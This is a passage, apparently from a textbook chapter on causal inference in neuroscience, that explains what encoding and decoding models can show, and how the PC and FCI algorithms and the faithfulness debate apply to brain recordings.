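| not used | relevant | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| not used | irrelevant | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| relevant | relevant | effect of S, direct or indirect | inconclusive |
| relevant | irrelevant | indirect effect of S | not a direct cause of R |
| irrelevant | relevant | not an effect of S, but gives context | not a cause of R, but gives context |
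| irrelevant | irrelevant | neither an effect nor context | neither a cause nor context |

No entry in the last column identifies a cause of behaviour.

Every firm conclusion in a row containing "irrelevant" also depends on faithfulness, because it treats a missing dependence as evidence of a missing arrow. Suppose X = S + H + N, as in Models A and B, but R = X − 3H + noise. The covariance of X and R is then 3 − 3 = 0. Someone using an encoding model would conclude that the neuron does not cause the response, although raising its firing by one unit raises R by one. Weichwald and colleagues reply that exact cancellation is unlikely unless some natural process favours it. But with a few hundred trials, a near-cancellation can look the same as an exact one. The conclusion that a variable is an effect of a randomised stimulus does not need faithfulness, because it is based on a dependence that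 is present.

If we also assume causal sufficiency, meaning that the measured variables have no hidden common causes, the encoding and decoding models can sometimes show which way an arrow points. If X₁ is relevant in both models of a stimulus S and X₂ only in decoding, the only diagram consistent with these results is S → X₁ ← X₂, so X₂ affects X₁. Grosse-Wentrup, Schölkopf and Hill used this reasoning in 2011 to conclude that gamma oscillations, which are fast rhythms, influence the slower sensorimotor rhythm. Their conclusion depends on causal sufficiency, because a hidden cause of both rhythms would give the same results.

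### A trial of the rules on EEG

Weichwald and colleagues applied the stimulus rules to EEG recordings from eighteen right-handed men who were planning to reach for a target. Each man wore 120 electrodes and made 250 reaching movements in front of a virtual scene. Each trial began with a blank scene, the signal to rest. After five seconds, two balls appeared, showing the positions of the man's arm and the target. This was the signal to plan the movement but not start it yet. S was the instruction, either rest or plan.

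The neural variables were the power of the 8–14 Hz rhythm in six sources, which the researchers separated from the mixed electrode signals. One source was in sensorimotor cortex and one in occipital cortex, which handles vision. Three were in areas linked to attention, and the sixth appeared to lie below the cortex. The researchers excluded one man because electrical activity from muscles had contaminated his recording. This left 17 men, with 444 to 498 samples each.

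For the encoding analysis, the researchers used a test that can detect both linear and non-linear dependence. For decoding, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and shuffled each variable 1,000 times. Accuracy ranged from 53 to 84 per cent, against 50 for guessing. To combine the men's results, they tested whether each variable's p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for an irrelevant variable. They counted a variable as relevant if this test gave p below 0.05, and as irrelevant if it gave p above 0.10.

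All six variables were relevant in encoding, but only the sensorimotor and occipital rhythms were relevant in decoding. Weichwald and colleagues concluded that the instruction directly affected at least one of these two rhythms and affected the other four variables only indirectly.

The evidence that the rhythms differ between rest and planning is strong, but it is less clear that the instruction to plan caused all of the difference. Rest always came first, so other changes during a trial, such as recovery from the previous movement, could contribute. The appearance of two balls on a blank screen could also change the occipital rhythm without any planning.

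The claim about indirect effects is weaker, because it treats a failure to find dependence as evidence of independence. The p-values for the four variables were 0.50, 0.34, 0.79 and 0.13, so the deep source only just passed the threshold. In the man whose trials were easiest to decode, at 84 per cent accuracy, all six rhythms varied with the instruction, yet shuffling either the sensorimotor or the occipital one did not significantly reduce accuracy. When several variables carry much the same information, removing one barely reduces accuracy, so a direct effect can look irrelevant. The researchers also note that tests based on shuffling are biased towards finding conditional dependence, so they can also find dependence where there is none.

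The researchers could not check their conclusions independently, but they note that the conclusions fit the roles usually assigned to these brain areas. The study also gives no evidence about the rules for behaviour, because they chose a stimulus-based experiment as the less ambiguous case. According to Weichwald and Peters, several later neuroimaging studies refined their results by combining encoding and decoding models.

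### Amygdala, hippocampus and memory

Weichwald and colleagues also applied the rules to a claim from a review of emotional memory. The review cited a correlation between activity in the amygdala and activity in the hippocampus as support for the view that the amygdala improves explicit memory, the kind people can consciously recall, by changing hippocampal activity.

The diagram for this claim is amygdala → hippocampus → memory. It predicts that amygdala activity is related to memory, and that the relation disappears once hippocampal activity is known. A researcher can test both predictions by checking whether the amygdala is relevant in an encoding model of memory and irrelevant in a decoding model that also includes hippocampal activity.

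But at least three other diagrams make the same predictions:

- amygdala ← hippocampus → memory;
- amygdala ← H → hippocampus → memory, with H hidden;
- amygdala ← hippocampus ← H → memory, with H hidden.

All three also imply the correlation that the review reported between the two regions. In the first two, which come from Weichwald and colleagues, the amygdala has no effect on memory. In the third, neither region affects memory. The two tests can show at most that the amygdala is not a direct cause of memory.

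Under causal sufficiency, the same results would imply that the hippocampus is a direct cause of memory, but would not determine the role of the amygdala. Causal sufficiency requires that no unrecorded part of the brain affects more than one of the three variables, which is hard to believe.

If amygdala activity still predicted memory after adjusting for hippocampal activity, that would count against the original claim. It would not be decisive, because brain scans measure hippocampal activity imprecisely. Adjusting for a noisy measurement removes only part of a correlation, as with pupil size and alertness, so amygdala activity could still predict memory even if the claim were true.

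### Why decoder weights mislead

Many researchers judge a channel's relevance by its weight in a linear decoder rather than by shuffling. The weights are the numbers the decoder multiplies each channel by before adding up the results. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show that channels with no information about the condition can have large weights.

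In the simplest example, one channel records a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and a second channel records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The second channel therefore gets as large a weight as the first, even though it does not contain the signal. In causal terms, it provides context, because the heartbeat affects both channels and the signal affects only the first.

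A channel that looks uninformative on its own can even get the larger weight. In another example, one channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition and the other only 0.04. The best linear decoder reaches 0.92 by giving the second channel twice the weight of the first, because the noise in the two channels is correlated and the second helps to cancel it. Conversely, *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) points out that if the fitting procedure penalises large weights, an informative voxel may get a weight of zero because other voxels are enough for decoding.

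Haufe and colleagues offer a remedy for linear decoders. Multiplying the weights w by the covariance matrix Σ of the channels gives an activation pattern:

a = Σw.

Each entry of a is the covariance between one channel and the decoder's output. In the heartbeat example, the output is the signal itself. If the signal has variance 1 and is independent of the heartbeat, the entries are correctly 1 for the first channel and 0 for the second. The method is still in use, for instance in *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*. It needs a good decoder, however, and *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) advises caution when accuracy is low. Non-linear decoders have the same problem but no remedy this simple, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tries to address it.

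Haufe and colleagues motivate their work with a surgeon who needs to know where it is safe to cut. An activation pattern would be better guidance than decoder weights, but it would not be enough, because the surgeon needs to know the effect of an intervention. The pattern turns a decoding result into an encoding result, with the limits of any encoding result. If the decoder predicts behaviour, the pattern shows where activity varies with behaviour, but activity in some of those places may not cause the behaviour.

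Decoding accuracy can also mislead. Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, argue that decoding analyses can pick up confounds that standard analyses remove. Suppose people apply one of two rules in a scanner, and a region is more active when the task feels harder. Some people find the first rule harder and others the second. The difference in activity between the rules cancels out when averaged over the group. But a decoder trained separately on each person can distinguish the rules in everyone, because accuracy does not depend on which rule produced more activity. The region then appears to represent the rule, even though its activity reflects only difficulty.

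Weichwald and colleagues equate these confounds with the variables that provide brain-state context. They regard decoders' use of them as an advantage because it gives information about causal structure that encoding models miss. This fits the heartbeat example better than the two-rules example, where the region's activity differs between rules within each person and so would also be relevant in an encoding model fitted to one person. In a passage quoted in Discover Magazine's *fMRI more voxels more problems*, Todd and colleagues object to claims that a region represents some information, but not to claims that it can predict behaviour.

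### Choice probability

Choice probability is an encoding result for behaviour, restricted to trials with the same stimulus. By the rules above, a value other than one half shows only that a neuron is a potential cause of the choice. *Predicting perceptual decisions from the activity of individual sensory neurons* notes that people often treat choice probability, at least implicitly, as evidence of a causal role.

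The feedforward reading, in which the neurons' noise influences the decision, was natural for area MT. Britten, Newsome and colleagues had already suggested in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* that MT might supply the signals for judging motion, because its neurons are so sensitive to motion. In the rival feedback reading, attention or the forming decision alters the sensory activity.

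The size of a choice probability says little about the size of a neuron's effect. Suppose that in Models A and B the animal answers "yes" when R is above zero and "no" otherwise, with the contrast fixed at its average. For normal variables, the choice probability is

1/2 + (2/π) arcsin(ρ/√2),

where ρ is the correlation between X and R. This correlation is 0.67 in Model A and 0.47 in Model B, which gives choice probabilities of 0.81 and 0.72. The neuron with no effect on the response has the higher choice probability. Values in real sensory neurons are usually much closer to one half, but the same reversal can happen there.

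Nienborg and Cumming designed an experiment to separate the two readings. They recorded V2 neurons that respond to binocular disparity, the difference between the two eyes' images that signals depth. *A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* describes how they divided each two-second stimulus into eight periods and added a small random change in disparity to each. They could then track, through the trial, how much these changes affected the monkey's choice and how strongly the neuron's activity was related to that choice.

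If the stimulus affects the choice through these neurons, and the neurons' noise also affects the choice, the two quantities should rise and fall together. Instead, they changed in different directions over the trial. The gain changes described earlier and the effects of reward size also counted against a purely feedforward account. The results are good evidence that feedback contributes to choice probability in V2, but they do not rule out a feedforward contribution.

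The same neuron may carry both stimulus-related and choice-related signals. According to *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, their contributions are difficult to separate, and choice probabilities may misrepresent activity when a neuron's responses to choice and stimulus do not correspond. Recording the timing of the signal helps, but silencing the neurons is a more direct test of whether the choice depends on them.

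### Decodable information and used information

Decoding a randomised stimulus S from a neural variable X shows that S affects X. It does not show that the brain uses the information, which would require X to affect something further on, and eventually behaviour. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) criticise a closely related inference, which they call the decoder's dictum, from the fact that information can be decoded from a brain region to the claim that the region represents it. They object that a classifier will use any difference between conditions that helps it tell them apart, whether or not later brain areas can use that difference too.

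Comparisons with other methods support their objection. With fMRI, motion is easier to decode from V1 than from MT, although MT is known to specialise in motion. Failure to decode is also poor evidence that an area lacks the information. In the anterior face areas of macaques, fMRI decoding could not recover the identity of a face, although single-neuron recordings show that neurons there carry strong information about identity.

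Decoding is best defended as a test of whether a region contains information, not whether the brain uses it. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* likewise suggests interpreting a model's accuracy and not its weights. If a linear decoder succeeds, the region contains the information in a fairly simple form, and neurons that add up weighted inputs could in principle read it. But fMRI measures pooled activity, and no neuron receives voxel values as input. Even when the information is available in principle, the brain may not use it.

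Another reply is to look for a link with behaviour. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein discuss an fMRI experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which people judged the category of a shape. Two visual regions carried information about the category. In one of them, lateral occipital cortex, the category was decodable on correct trials but not on incorrect ones. This suggests that only lateral occipital cortex guides the judgement, but feedback carrying a signal about the choice could produce the same result. That signal would make the category easier to decode on correct trials, when the choice matches the category, and harder on incorrect trials, when it doesn't.

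MRC CBU's *Does decoding the brain tell us about the mind* (2021) describes a similar comparison by Woolgar and colleagues. Activity in frontal and parietal regions, but not elsewhere in the brain, predicted what sort of error a person would make. This links brain activity to behaviour more specifically than a correlation with accuracy alone would, but a common cause of the activity and the errors could still explain it.

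Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein accept that predicting behaviour makes it more plausible that the brain uses the decoded information, but they think this is not enough to show that the brain represents it. For example, activity in V1 can predict whether someone sees a visual illusion because early processing affects later processing, so V1 may help to cause the person's report without representing the report's content. They prefer to test a specific model of how the brain turns activity into decisions.

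Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, tested such a model with images of objects. A classifier draws a boundary between two categories of brain activity, such as responses to animate and inanimate objects. If the brain uses a similar boundary, people should respond faster to images whose activity lies far from it, because those images are clearer cases. The researchers used two fMRI data sets, one with 92 images and the other with 118, each from 15 participants. They compared the distances with the reaction times of other people recruited online, 50 for each task.

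| Categories | Voxels with decodable information | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first data set | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Animate or inanimate, second data set | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate, 0 for inanimate |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 for faces, 0 for bodies |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | 0 for either |
| Food or not food | 1,092 | 0 for food, 154 for not food |

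Decodable information was much more widespread than information that predicted reaction times. For animate objects, the share of voxels that predicted reaction times increased towards the later areas of the ventral visual stream, the pathway most involved in recognising objects. Grootswagers and colleagues conclude that the information in those later areas is in a form the brain can read. They allow that the brain may read the remaining decodable information in another way or use it for another task.

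One group of people gave the reaction times and another was scanned. The advantage is that the scanned group was doing an unrelated task, so the effort of categorising the images could not have produced the patterns. But activity in one person's brain cannot have affected how fast someone else pressed a key, so the correlation must come from properties of the images that influenced both. Concluding that the brain uses the decoded information requires assuming that the people who responded had similar activity, and that this activity affected their speed. Grootswagers and colleagues acknowledge that larger or more colourful objects might produce both clearer patterns and faster responses. They say that the critical test requires causal methods, such as magnetic stimulation of the areas they found.

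## Searching for causes when no common cause is hidden

Encoding and decoding models test each neural variable in two ways, on its own and given all the other recorded variables. Causal search algorithms also test it given smaller sets of those variables, then look for the diagrams that fit all the results. The simplest algorithms assume that the recordings include every common cause of the recorded variables. Brain recordings rarely meet this assumption, but the algorithms that drop it build on the same steps.

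### Three assumptions

Suppose a picture's contrast (S) affects a visual area (X₁), which affects both a second area (X₂) and the speed of the response (R). The arrows are S → X₁, X₁ → X₂ and X₁ → R.

The causal Markov condition is the assumption that each variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. In this example, among trials with the same activity in X₁, neither the contrast nor X₂ helps to predict the response. The d-separation rule gives all the independences that follow from the condition. Weichwald and Peters note that any structural causal model without loops satisfies the condition if its noise terms are independent. With brain data, problems more often come from the measurements. An fMRI voxel pools the activity of many neurons, so trials with the same voxel value can still differ in the activity that affects the response.

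Causal sufficiency means that the recorded variables have no hidden common causes. A cause of only one variable can go unrecorded, because it becomes part of that variable's noise. But if alertness affects both X₁ and R, it has to be recorded. Zhu, Tay and Zhang (2026), in *Causal discovery methods in psychological research*, point out that researchers who use regression to estimate causal relationships also need this assumption, so needing it isn't a weakness specific to causal search.

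Faithfulness is the assumption that there are no independences beyond those the diagram implies. Without it, no data could remove an arrow. Zhang and Spirtes explain in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* (2008) that a diagram with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so the Markov condition alone makes it compatible with any data. Faithfulness allows an investigator to treat an independence as evidence that an arrow is missing. For neural data, it rules out cases such as an excitatory and an inhibitory pathway that cancel exactly.

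The basic algorithms also assume that the diagram has no loops and that trials are independent draws from one distribution. Animals learn, tire and react to their last reward, so consecutive trials rarely meet the second assumption exactly.

### The PC algorithm on four variables

The PC algorithm takes its name from the first names of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, and is one of the search methods in Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines's *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. It relies on a consequence of the three assumptions: two variables have an arrow between them if and only if no set of the other measured variables makes them independent. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, describe these steps:

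1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent.
3. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent given one neighbour of either, then given two neighbours, and so on. Note which set separated each pair.
4. Wherever A and C are both connected to B but not to each other, draw A → B ← C if B was not in the set that separated A and C.
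5. If an arrow A → B meets a line B – C, and A and C are not connected, draw B → C. Otherwise B would be a collider that step 4 should have found. A few similar rules direct other lines.

Using only neighbours in step 3 greatly reduces the number of tests. With 20 variables, testing all 190 pairs given every possible set of the other 18 variables would take about 50 million tests. If the true diagram has few arrows, most variables soon have few neighbours, so PC can handle tens of thousands of variables.

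To run it on the example, let S have variance 1, and let X₁ = S + noise, X₂ = X₁ + noise and R = X₁ + noise, where all the noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. With unlimited trials, the tests give these results:

| Pair | Correlation | Correlation given X₁ | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and X₁ | 0.71 | – | stays |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.82 | – | stays |
| X₁ and R | 0.82 | – | stays |
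| S and R | 0.58 | 0 | removed |
| S and X₂ | 0.58 | 0 | removed |
| X₂ and R | 0.67 | 0 | removed |

PC starts with six lines. Step 2 removes none of them, because every pair is correlated. Step 3 removes three, leaving only the lines between X₁ and each of the other variables. Step 4 finds no collider, because X₁ was in the separating set each time, so step 5 has no arrow to start from. At most one arrow can point into X₁, because two would form a collider, so four diagrams are left.

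| Diagram | Effect of X₁ on R | Effect of X₂ on R |
|---|---|---|
| S → X₁, X₁ → X₂, X₁ → R | 1 | 0 |
| X₁ → S, X₁ → X₂, X₁ → R | 1 | 0 |
| X₂ → X₁, X₁ → S, X₁ → R | 1 | 0.67 |
| R → X₁, X₁ → S, X₁ → X₂ | 0 | 0 |

The experimenter chose the contrast at random, so nothing in the brain can affect S, and the line between S and X₁ must be S → X₁. An arrow from X₂ to X₁ would make X₁ a collider and leave S and X₂ uncorrelated. They are correlated, so the arrow must be X₁ → X₂. By the same reasoning, the last arrow is X₁ → R, which leaves only the first diagram.

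X₂ accounts for 44 per cent of the variance of the response, but setting X₂ would not change the response. Setting X₁ one unit higher would change the response by one unit. The rules for encoding and decoding models never identified a cause of behaviour, because each rule dealt with either a stimulus or a response, whereas this analysis includes both the randomised stimulus and the response. The analysis would also have revealed some hidden common causes. For example, if alertness affected both X₁ and the response, contrast would still help to predict the response among trials with the same X₁.

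### What an equivalence class has in common

The four diagrams form an equivalence class, the set of all diagrams that imply the same conditional independences. In 1990 Thomas Verma and Pearl showed that two diagrams without loops are equivalent if and only if they have the same skeleton and the same unshielded colliders. The skeleton is the diagram with the arrowheads removed. A collider A → B ← C is unshielded if no arrow connects A and C.

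Some classes have only one member. Suppose an experimenter records alertness (H) as well as contrast, and the true diagram is S → X₁ ← H with X₁ → R. PC finds S and H independent without conditioning on X₁, so it draws both arrows into X₁. Step 5 then gives X₁ → R. This fixes every arrow, even without using the knowledge that contrast was random or that the response came last. If no test removes a line, however, 24 diagrams of the four variables remain, one for each possible causal order.

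### Testing independence on real trials

The zeros in the example assume unlimited data. With a real recording, each one is the outcome of a statistical test. If all the variables are normal, the usual test uses the partial correlation. To find it for X and R given Z, regress each of them on Z and correlate what is left over:

ρ(X, R | Z) = (ρ(X, R) − ρ(X, Z) ρ(R, Z)) / √((1 − ρ(X, Z)²)(1 − ρ(R, Z)²)).

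For X₂ and R given X₁, the numerator is 0.67 − 0.82 × 0.82, which is 0 apart from rounding. For categories such as left and right, the investigator can use tests on tables of counts. For continuous variables with curved relationships, there are kernel tests, which use a measure of similarity to check, roughly, whether trials that are alike in X also tend to be alike in R after allowing for Z. The rest of the search is the same whichever test the investigator uses.

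However, no test of conditional independence works for every distribution. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) considered tests that wrongly reject conditional independence at most, say, 5 per cent of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. They proved that if Z is continuous, such a test also has at most a 5 per cent chance of detecting any real dependence, however many trials there are. Intuitively, a continuous variable can carry unlimited detail. If two neurons both responded to the tenth decimal place of an arousal level, they would be independent given arousal, but no realistic number of trials would show it.

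Ordinary independence is easier to test, because shuffling one variable across trials shows what chance would produce. Conditioning on a variable with a few values is also manageable, since an experimenter with four contrast levels, for example, can run a separate test at each level. But the crucial tests in the example condition on neural activity, which is continuous or nearly so.

An investigator therefore has to assume something about how the variables depend on Z. Shah and Peters propose a test that makes this assumption fairly easy to judge. It predicts X from Z and R from Z by any suitable regression method, then checks whether the prediction errors have a covariance of zero. The test is valid if the two regressions are accurate enough. Checking for full independence of the errors would be a mistake. Suppose arousal doesn't change the average activity of two neurons but scales their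 fluctuations. The errors are then large on the same trials, and hence dependent, although the neurons are independent given arousal. Because the test checks only the covariance, it misses a dependence that is positive at some levels of arousal and equally negative at others.

### How one wrong test spreads

Suppose every test in the four-variable example is correct except the one for S and R, which misses their correlation. Step 2 removes the line between them and records an empty separating set. X₁ is not in that set, so step 4 draws S → X₁ ← R. Step 5 then adds X₁ → X₂. This one error makes both brain areas appear to be effects of the response.

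This could easily happen. If S and X₁ correlate at 0.3, and so do X₁ and R, then S and R correlate at 0.09 in the chain S → X₁ → R. With 200 trials and the usual 5 per cent threshold, a test detects a correlation of 0.3 about 99 times in 100, but a correlation of 0.09 only about one time in four. PC treats variables as independent when the test fails to detect dependence, so small data sets tend to produce diagrams with too few lines and some wrongly placed arrows. An experimenter who had recorded X₁ before the response would at least know that R → X₁ is impossible.

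The order in which the investigator lists the variables can also change the diagram the algorithm produces from the same data, because an early mistake changes which neighbours are available for later tests. Colombo and Maathuis (2014) describe this problem in *Order-Independent Constraint-Based Causal Structure Learning* and propose versions of the algorithm that don't depend on the order.

*Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang, 2006) changes step 4 instead. Its Conservative PC algorithm checks every relevant set that separates A and C, not just the first one it finds. If B belongs to some of these sets but not to others, the algorithm leaves the directions undecided. In the example, S and R appear independent both on their own and given X₁, so the algorithm would not draw R → X₁. Zhang and Spirtes report that in simulations with moderate sample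 sizes, this version was significantly more reliable than PC and almost as fast, even when faithfulness held.

Noisy measurements cause the opposite error. Suppose the recording of X₁ equals its true value plus an error of variance 1. Conditioning on the recording leaves a correlation of 0.32 between S and R, 0.32 between S and X₂, and 0.40 between X₂ and R. With enough trials, PC keeps all six lines, and six diagrams remain possible even if we know that S was random. Weichwald and Peters warn that neuroimaging's indirect, spatially smeared measurements spoil conditional independences. Careful testing and a large sample don't help, because the recorded variables really are dependent.

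### Scores and the shape of the noise

Score-based methods fit whole diagrams to the data instead of making a chain of yes-or-no decisions. They score each diagram by how well it fits, minus a penalty for complexity. A common score, the Bayesian information criterion, is the log-likelihood minus half the logarithm of the number of trials for each free parameter. With 1,000 trials, the penalty for three unnecessary arrows in a linear model is about 10 units of log-likelihood, far more than the arrows usually add by fitting noise.

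There are 543 possible diagrams for four variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ for ten, which is too many for an algorithm to try. Greedy equivalence search moves between equivalence classes, first adding connections while the score improves and then removing them. For linear models with normal noise, the search can still find only an equivalence class. The four diagrams in the example would all get the same score.

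Other methods can choose within a class by assuming more about the noise. LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) assumes linear effects and noise that is not normal. Suppose X is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and R is X plus noise that is also 1 or −1. Predicting R from X leaves an error of 1 or −1, equally often for either value of X. In the other direction, R can be −2, 0 or 2, and the best line for predicting X from R has a slope of one half. Its error is 0 when R is −2 or 2, but 1 or −1 when R is 0. This error is uncorrelated with R but still depends on it, so only the true direction, X → R, leaves an error independent of the predictor.

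If both variables were normal, the errors would be independent in both directions and the asymmetry would disappear. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, warns that noise close to normal gives little information about direction in a finite sample, and that hidden common causes and measurement error create further problems. Signals that sum the activity of many neurons tend towards a normal distribution, so some recordings are likely to give LiNGAM more information about direction than others.

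Ni also describes methods that assume the noise in every variable has the same variance. These methods can determine the direction of arrows even when the noise is normally distributed, but rescaling a variable can break the assumption. This is a serious drawback in neuroscience, where one variable may be measured in spikes per second and another in microvolts.

### The dispute over faithfulness

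The simplest failure of faithfulness has two paths with opposite effects. Suppose an input area X excites the circuit that produces a response, and also excites inhibitory neurons I that suppress it:

I = 2X + noise; R = X − 0.5I + noise.

X and both noise terms are independent and normal with variance 1. The direct path raises R by 1 for each unit of X, and the path through I lowers it by 2 × 0.5 = 1. These effects cancel, so X and R are independent even though X directly causes R.

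PC immediately removes the line between X and R. X and I are still correlated, and so are I and R, so step 4 draws X → I ← R. This diagram correctly implies that setting X would not change the response. But it wrongly implies that the inhibitory neurons have no effect on the response, when raising I by one unit lowers R by 0.5. It would also mislead someone planning to block the inhibition with a drug, since X would then raise R by a full unit.

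Spirtes and colleagues argue that such cases are extremely rare. If a is the strength of the direct path and b and c are the strengths of the two links along the other, the effects cancel only when a = −bc. In the three-dimensional space of possible values, the solutions to this equation form a surface, which has no volume (mathematicians say it has measure zero). So if the strengths come from any smooth probability distribution, the chance of exact cancellation is zero.

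The philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the economist Kevin Hoover object that cancellation is likely when someone is trying to achieve it. A policymaker, for example, may adjust one path to offset another. Evolution and learning could produce similar cancellation in a nervous system without anyone intending it. Excitation and inhibition in the cortex tend to rise and fall together, and homeostatic processes return activity towards a set level after a disturbance.

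Andersen (2013) develops the biological objection in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*. Rational numbers also have measure zero among the real numbers, yet people meet them constantly because they don't pick numbers at random, and organisms don't get their causal strengths at random either. Andersen's main example is sea slugs in estuaries, where the saltiness of the water varies widely. Two kinds of ion pump in their muscle cells together keep the internal ion balance steady. Slugs with badly matched pumps would have died, so the survivors' causal strengths cluster around the point of balance. Across the slugs' normal range of conditions, internal saltiness is independent of external saltiness, even though external saltiness affects it in several ways.

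Andersen adds that the balance can mislead even when it is inexact. Measurement error can hide a small mismatch, and slow sampling can hide even a large one. If a system recovers from a disturbance in 50 milliseconds, a device that takes a reading every 500 milliseconds will usually miss the change. This is a practical worry for brain imaging with fMRI, which typically takes a second or more per image. Andersen concludes that investigators of such systems should start by expecting at least one misleading independence.

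In *Nancy Cartwright and Bayes Net Methods* (2007), Glymour dismisses all of Cartwright's criticisms of these methods as "false or at best fractionally true". Zhang and Spirtes reply more usefully, because they concede part of the objection. They accept that the argument from measure zero does little to reassure people who worry about the worst case, and that it depends on what is known about a system. But they show that many failures of faithfulness can be detected from the data.

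Some failures involve no cancellation. In one of their examples, a dog bites the right hand of a man who is about to set off a bomb, so he presses the button with his left. The bite affects which hand he uses, and pressing the button causes the explosion, but the explosion happens with or without the bite. A neural variable that only determined which paw an animal used to press a lever would be similar. In both cases, the first and last variables are independent, both on their own and given the middle one. No diagram of the three variables is faithful to that pattern, so Conservative PC would detect the problem.

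They also discuss a bell that rings with probability 0.2 if two tossed coins match and 0.8 if they don't. Neither coin alone predicts whether the bell rings. If a response depended in the same way on whether two neurons agreed, PC would remove every line in step 2 and miss both causes. Testing whether each neuron predicts the response given the other could in principle reveal the failure, but PC would never run that test.

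Zhang and Spirtes prove that, given the Markov condition and a true diagram with no unnecessary arrows, a failure can go undetected only if it involves a triangle, meaning three variables, each directly connected to the other two, with effects that cancel. The diagram of X, I and R is a triangle. Suppose the experimenter also records the excitatory neurons E that carry the direct path, so that E = X + noise and R = E − 0.5I + noise. X and R are then independent both on their own and given E and I together. This is a contradictory pattern like the one in the bomb example, so Conservative PC would leave the lines from X to E and from X to I undirected. It would correctly draw E → R and I → R, because E and I are independent given X alone.

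Andersen says in a footnote that the diagram of the slug's two pumps lacks the triangular form that Zhang and Spirtes's methods could detect. This seems backwards, since the detectable failures are the ones without a triangle. But detecting them requires measuring both pumps. If the investigator records only one, the path through the other becomes a direct arrow, and the diagram then contains a triangle. Brain recordings leave out most of the cells along any path, so Andersen's worry applies to them more strongly than the theorem might suggest. Knowing the order of events helps, because if the inhibitory neurons fire before the response, the arrow from R to I is impossible and the investigator can tell that an assumption has failed.

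Another common defence of faithfulness is that a faithful diagram, if there is one, is always simpler than any other diagram that fits the data equally well. But in the two-path example, the false diagram has two arrows and the true one has three, so choosing the simpler diagram gives the wrong answer. Zhang and Spirtes call the simplicity principle controversial and point out that it doesn't show that a faithful diagram exists.

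*When Dependence Disappears* (2026) describes how dependence can vanish without two matched paths. In many systems with changing states, a cause raises its effect in one state and lowers it in another. Suppose X speeds up a response R during one phase of a brain rhythm and slows it down equally during the other, and nobody records the phase. If the two phases are equally common, X and R are uncorrelated. According to the paper, exact independence is rare in such systems, and X and R are still dependent in this example because R becomes more variable the further X is from zero. A kernel test could detect that change with enough trials, but a correlation test would very likely miss it however many trials there were.

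## Searching for causes when common causes are hidden

Brain recordings nearly always leave out some common causes of the recorded variables, such as unrecorded neurons and changes in alertness. In *Identification of causal relations in neuroimaging data with latent confounders* (2016), Grosse-Wentrup, Janzing and colleagues list others that depend on the measuring technique. An fMRI analysis may leave out a region that influences two of the regions it includes. The heartbeat disturbs electrodes on the surface of the brain, and in EEG the electric field from one source spreads to many sensors. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues warn that it is hard to anticipate every possible confounder. Weichwald and Peters think that data sets in cognitive neuroscience most likely violate the assumption that all relevant variables were observed.

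The PC algorithm can give contradictory results when a common cause is hidden. In Model A, contrast (S) and alertness (H) both affect the firing rate (X), but only alertness affects the response (R). Suppose a larger promised reward (W) also speeds up the response, and the experimenter records everything except alertness. S is then independent of R, so PC draws S → X ← R. X is independent of W, so PC also draws X → R ← W. The line between X and R now has an arrowhead at both ends, which makes sense only if X and R have a hidden common cause.

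### FCI and its edge marks

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines developed the fast causal inference algorithm, or FCI, for data with hidden common causes. One can always add another hidden variable to a diagram, so FCI can't list every diagram that fits the data. It instead draws a partial ancestral graph, which contains only the recorded variables and shows what all the fitting diagrams have in common. Each line in this graph has a mark at both ends. On a line between X and R, the mark at X has one of three meanings:

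- an arrowhead means that X is not a cause of R, even indirectly;
- a plain end, or tail, means that X is a direct or indirect cause of R;
- a circle means that X is a cause of R in some of the fitting diagrams but not in others.

These marks combine as follows, provided that selection of trials or people played no part.

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → R | X causes R, though a hidden variable may also affect both |
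| X ↔ R | neither causes the other, and a hidden variable affects both |
| X o→ R | R does not cause X; X causes R, or a hidden variable affects both, or both are true |
| X o–o R | X and R are connected, but the direction is unknown |

FCI begins by removing lines as PC does. Testing only sets of neighbours isn't always enough when there are hidden variables, so FCI also tests some larger sets. The remaining lines all start with a circle at each end. When FCI finds a collider, it puts arrowheads at the collider and leaves the other ends unchanged. Further rules then replace some of the remaining circles. According to Ni, the full set of rules recovers every mark that conditional independences can determine.

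The example with reward has the same structure as one that Glymour and colleagues use to explain the algorithm. FCI's output is

S o→ X ↔ R ←o W.

The double-headed arrow means that the neuron and the response share a hidden cause and that neither affects the other. This is correct, even though nobody recorded the hidden cause, alertness. The circle at S means that contrast may affect the neuron, share a hidden cause with it, or both. Glymour and colleagues note that no algorithm based only on conditional independences can distinguish these possibilities. An experimenter who picked the contrast at random can replace that circle with a tail.

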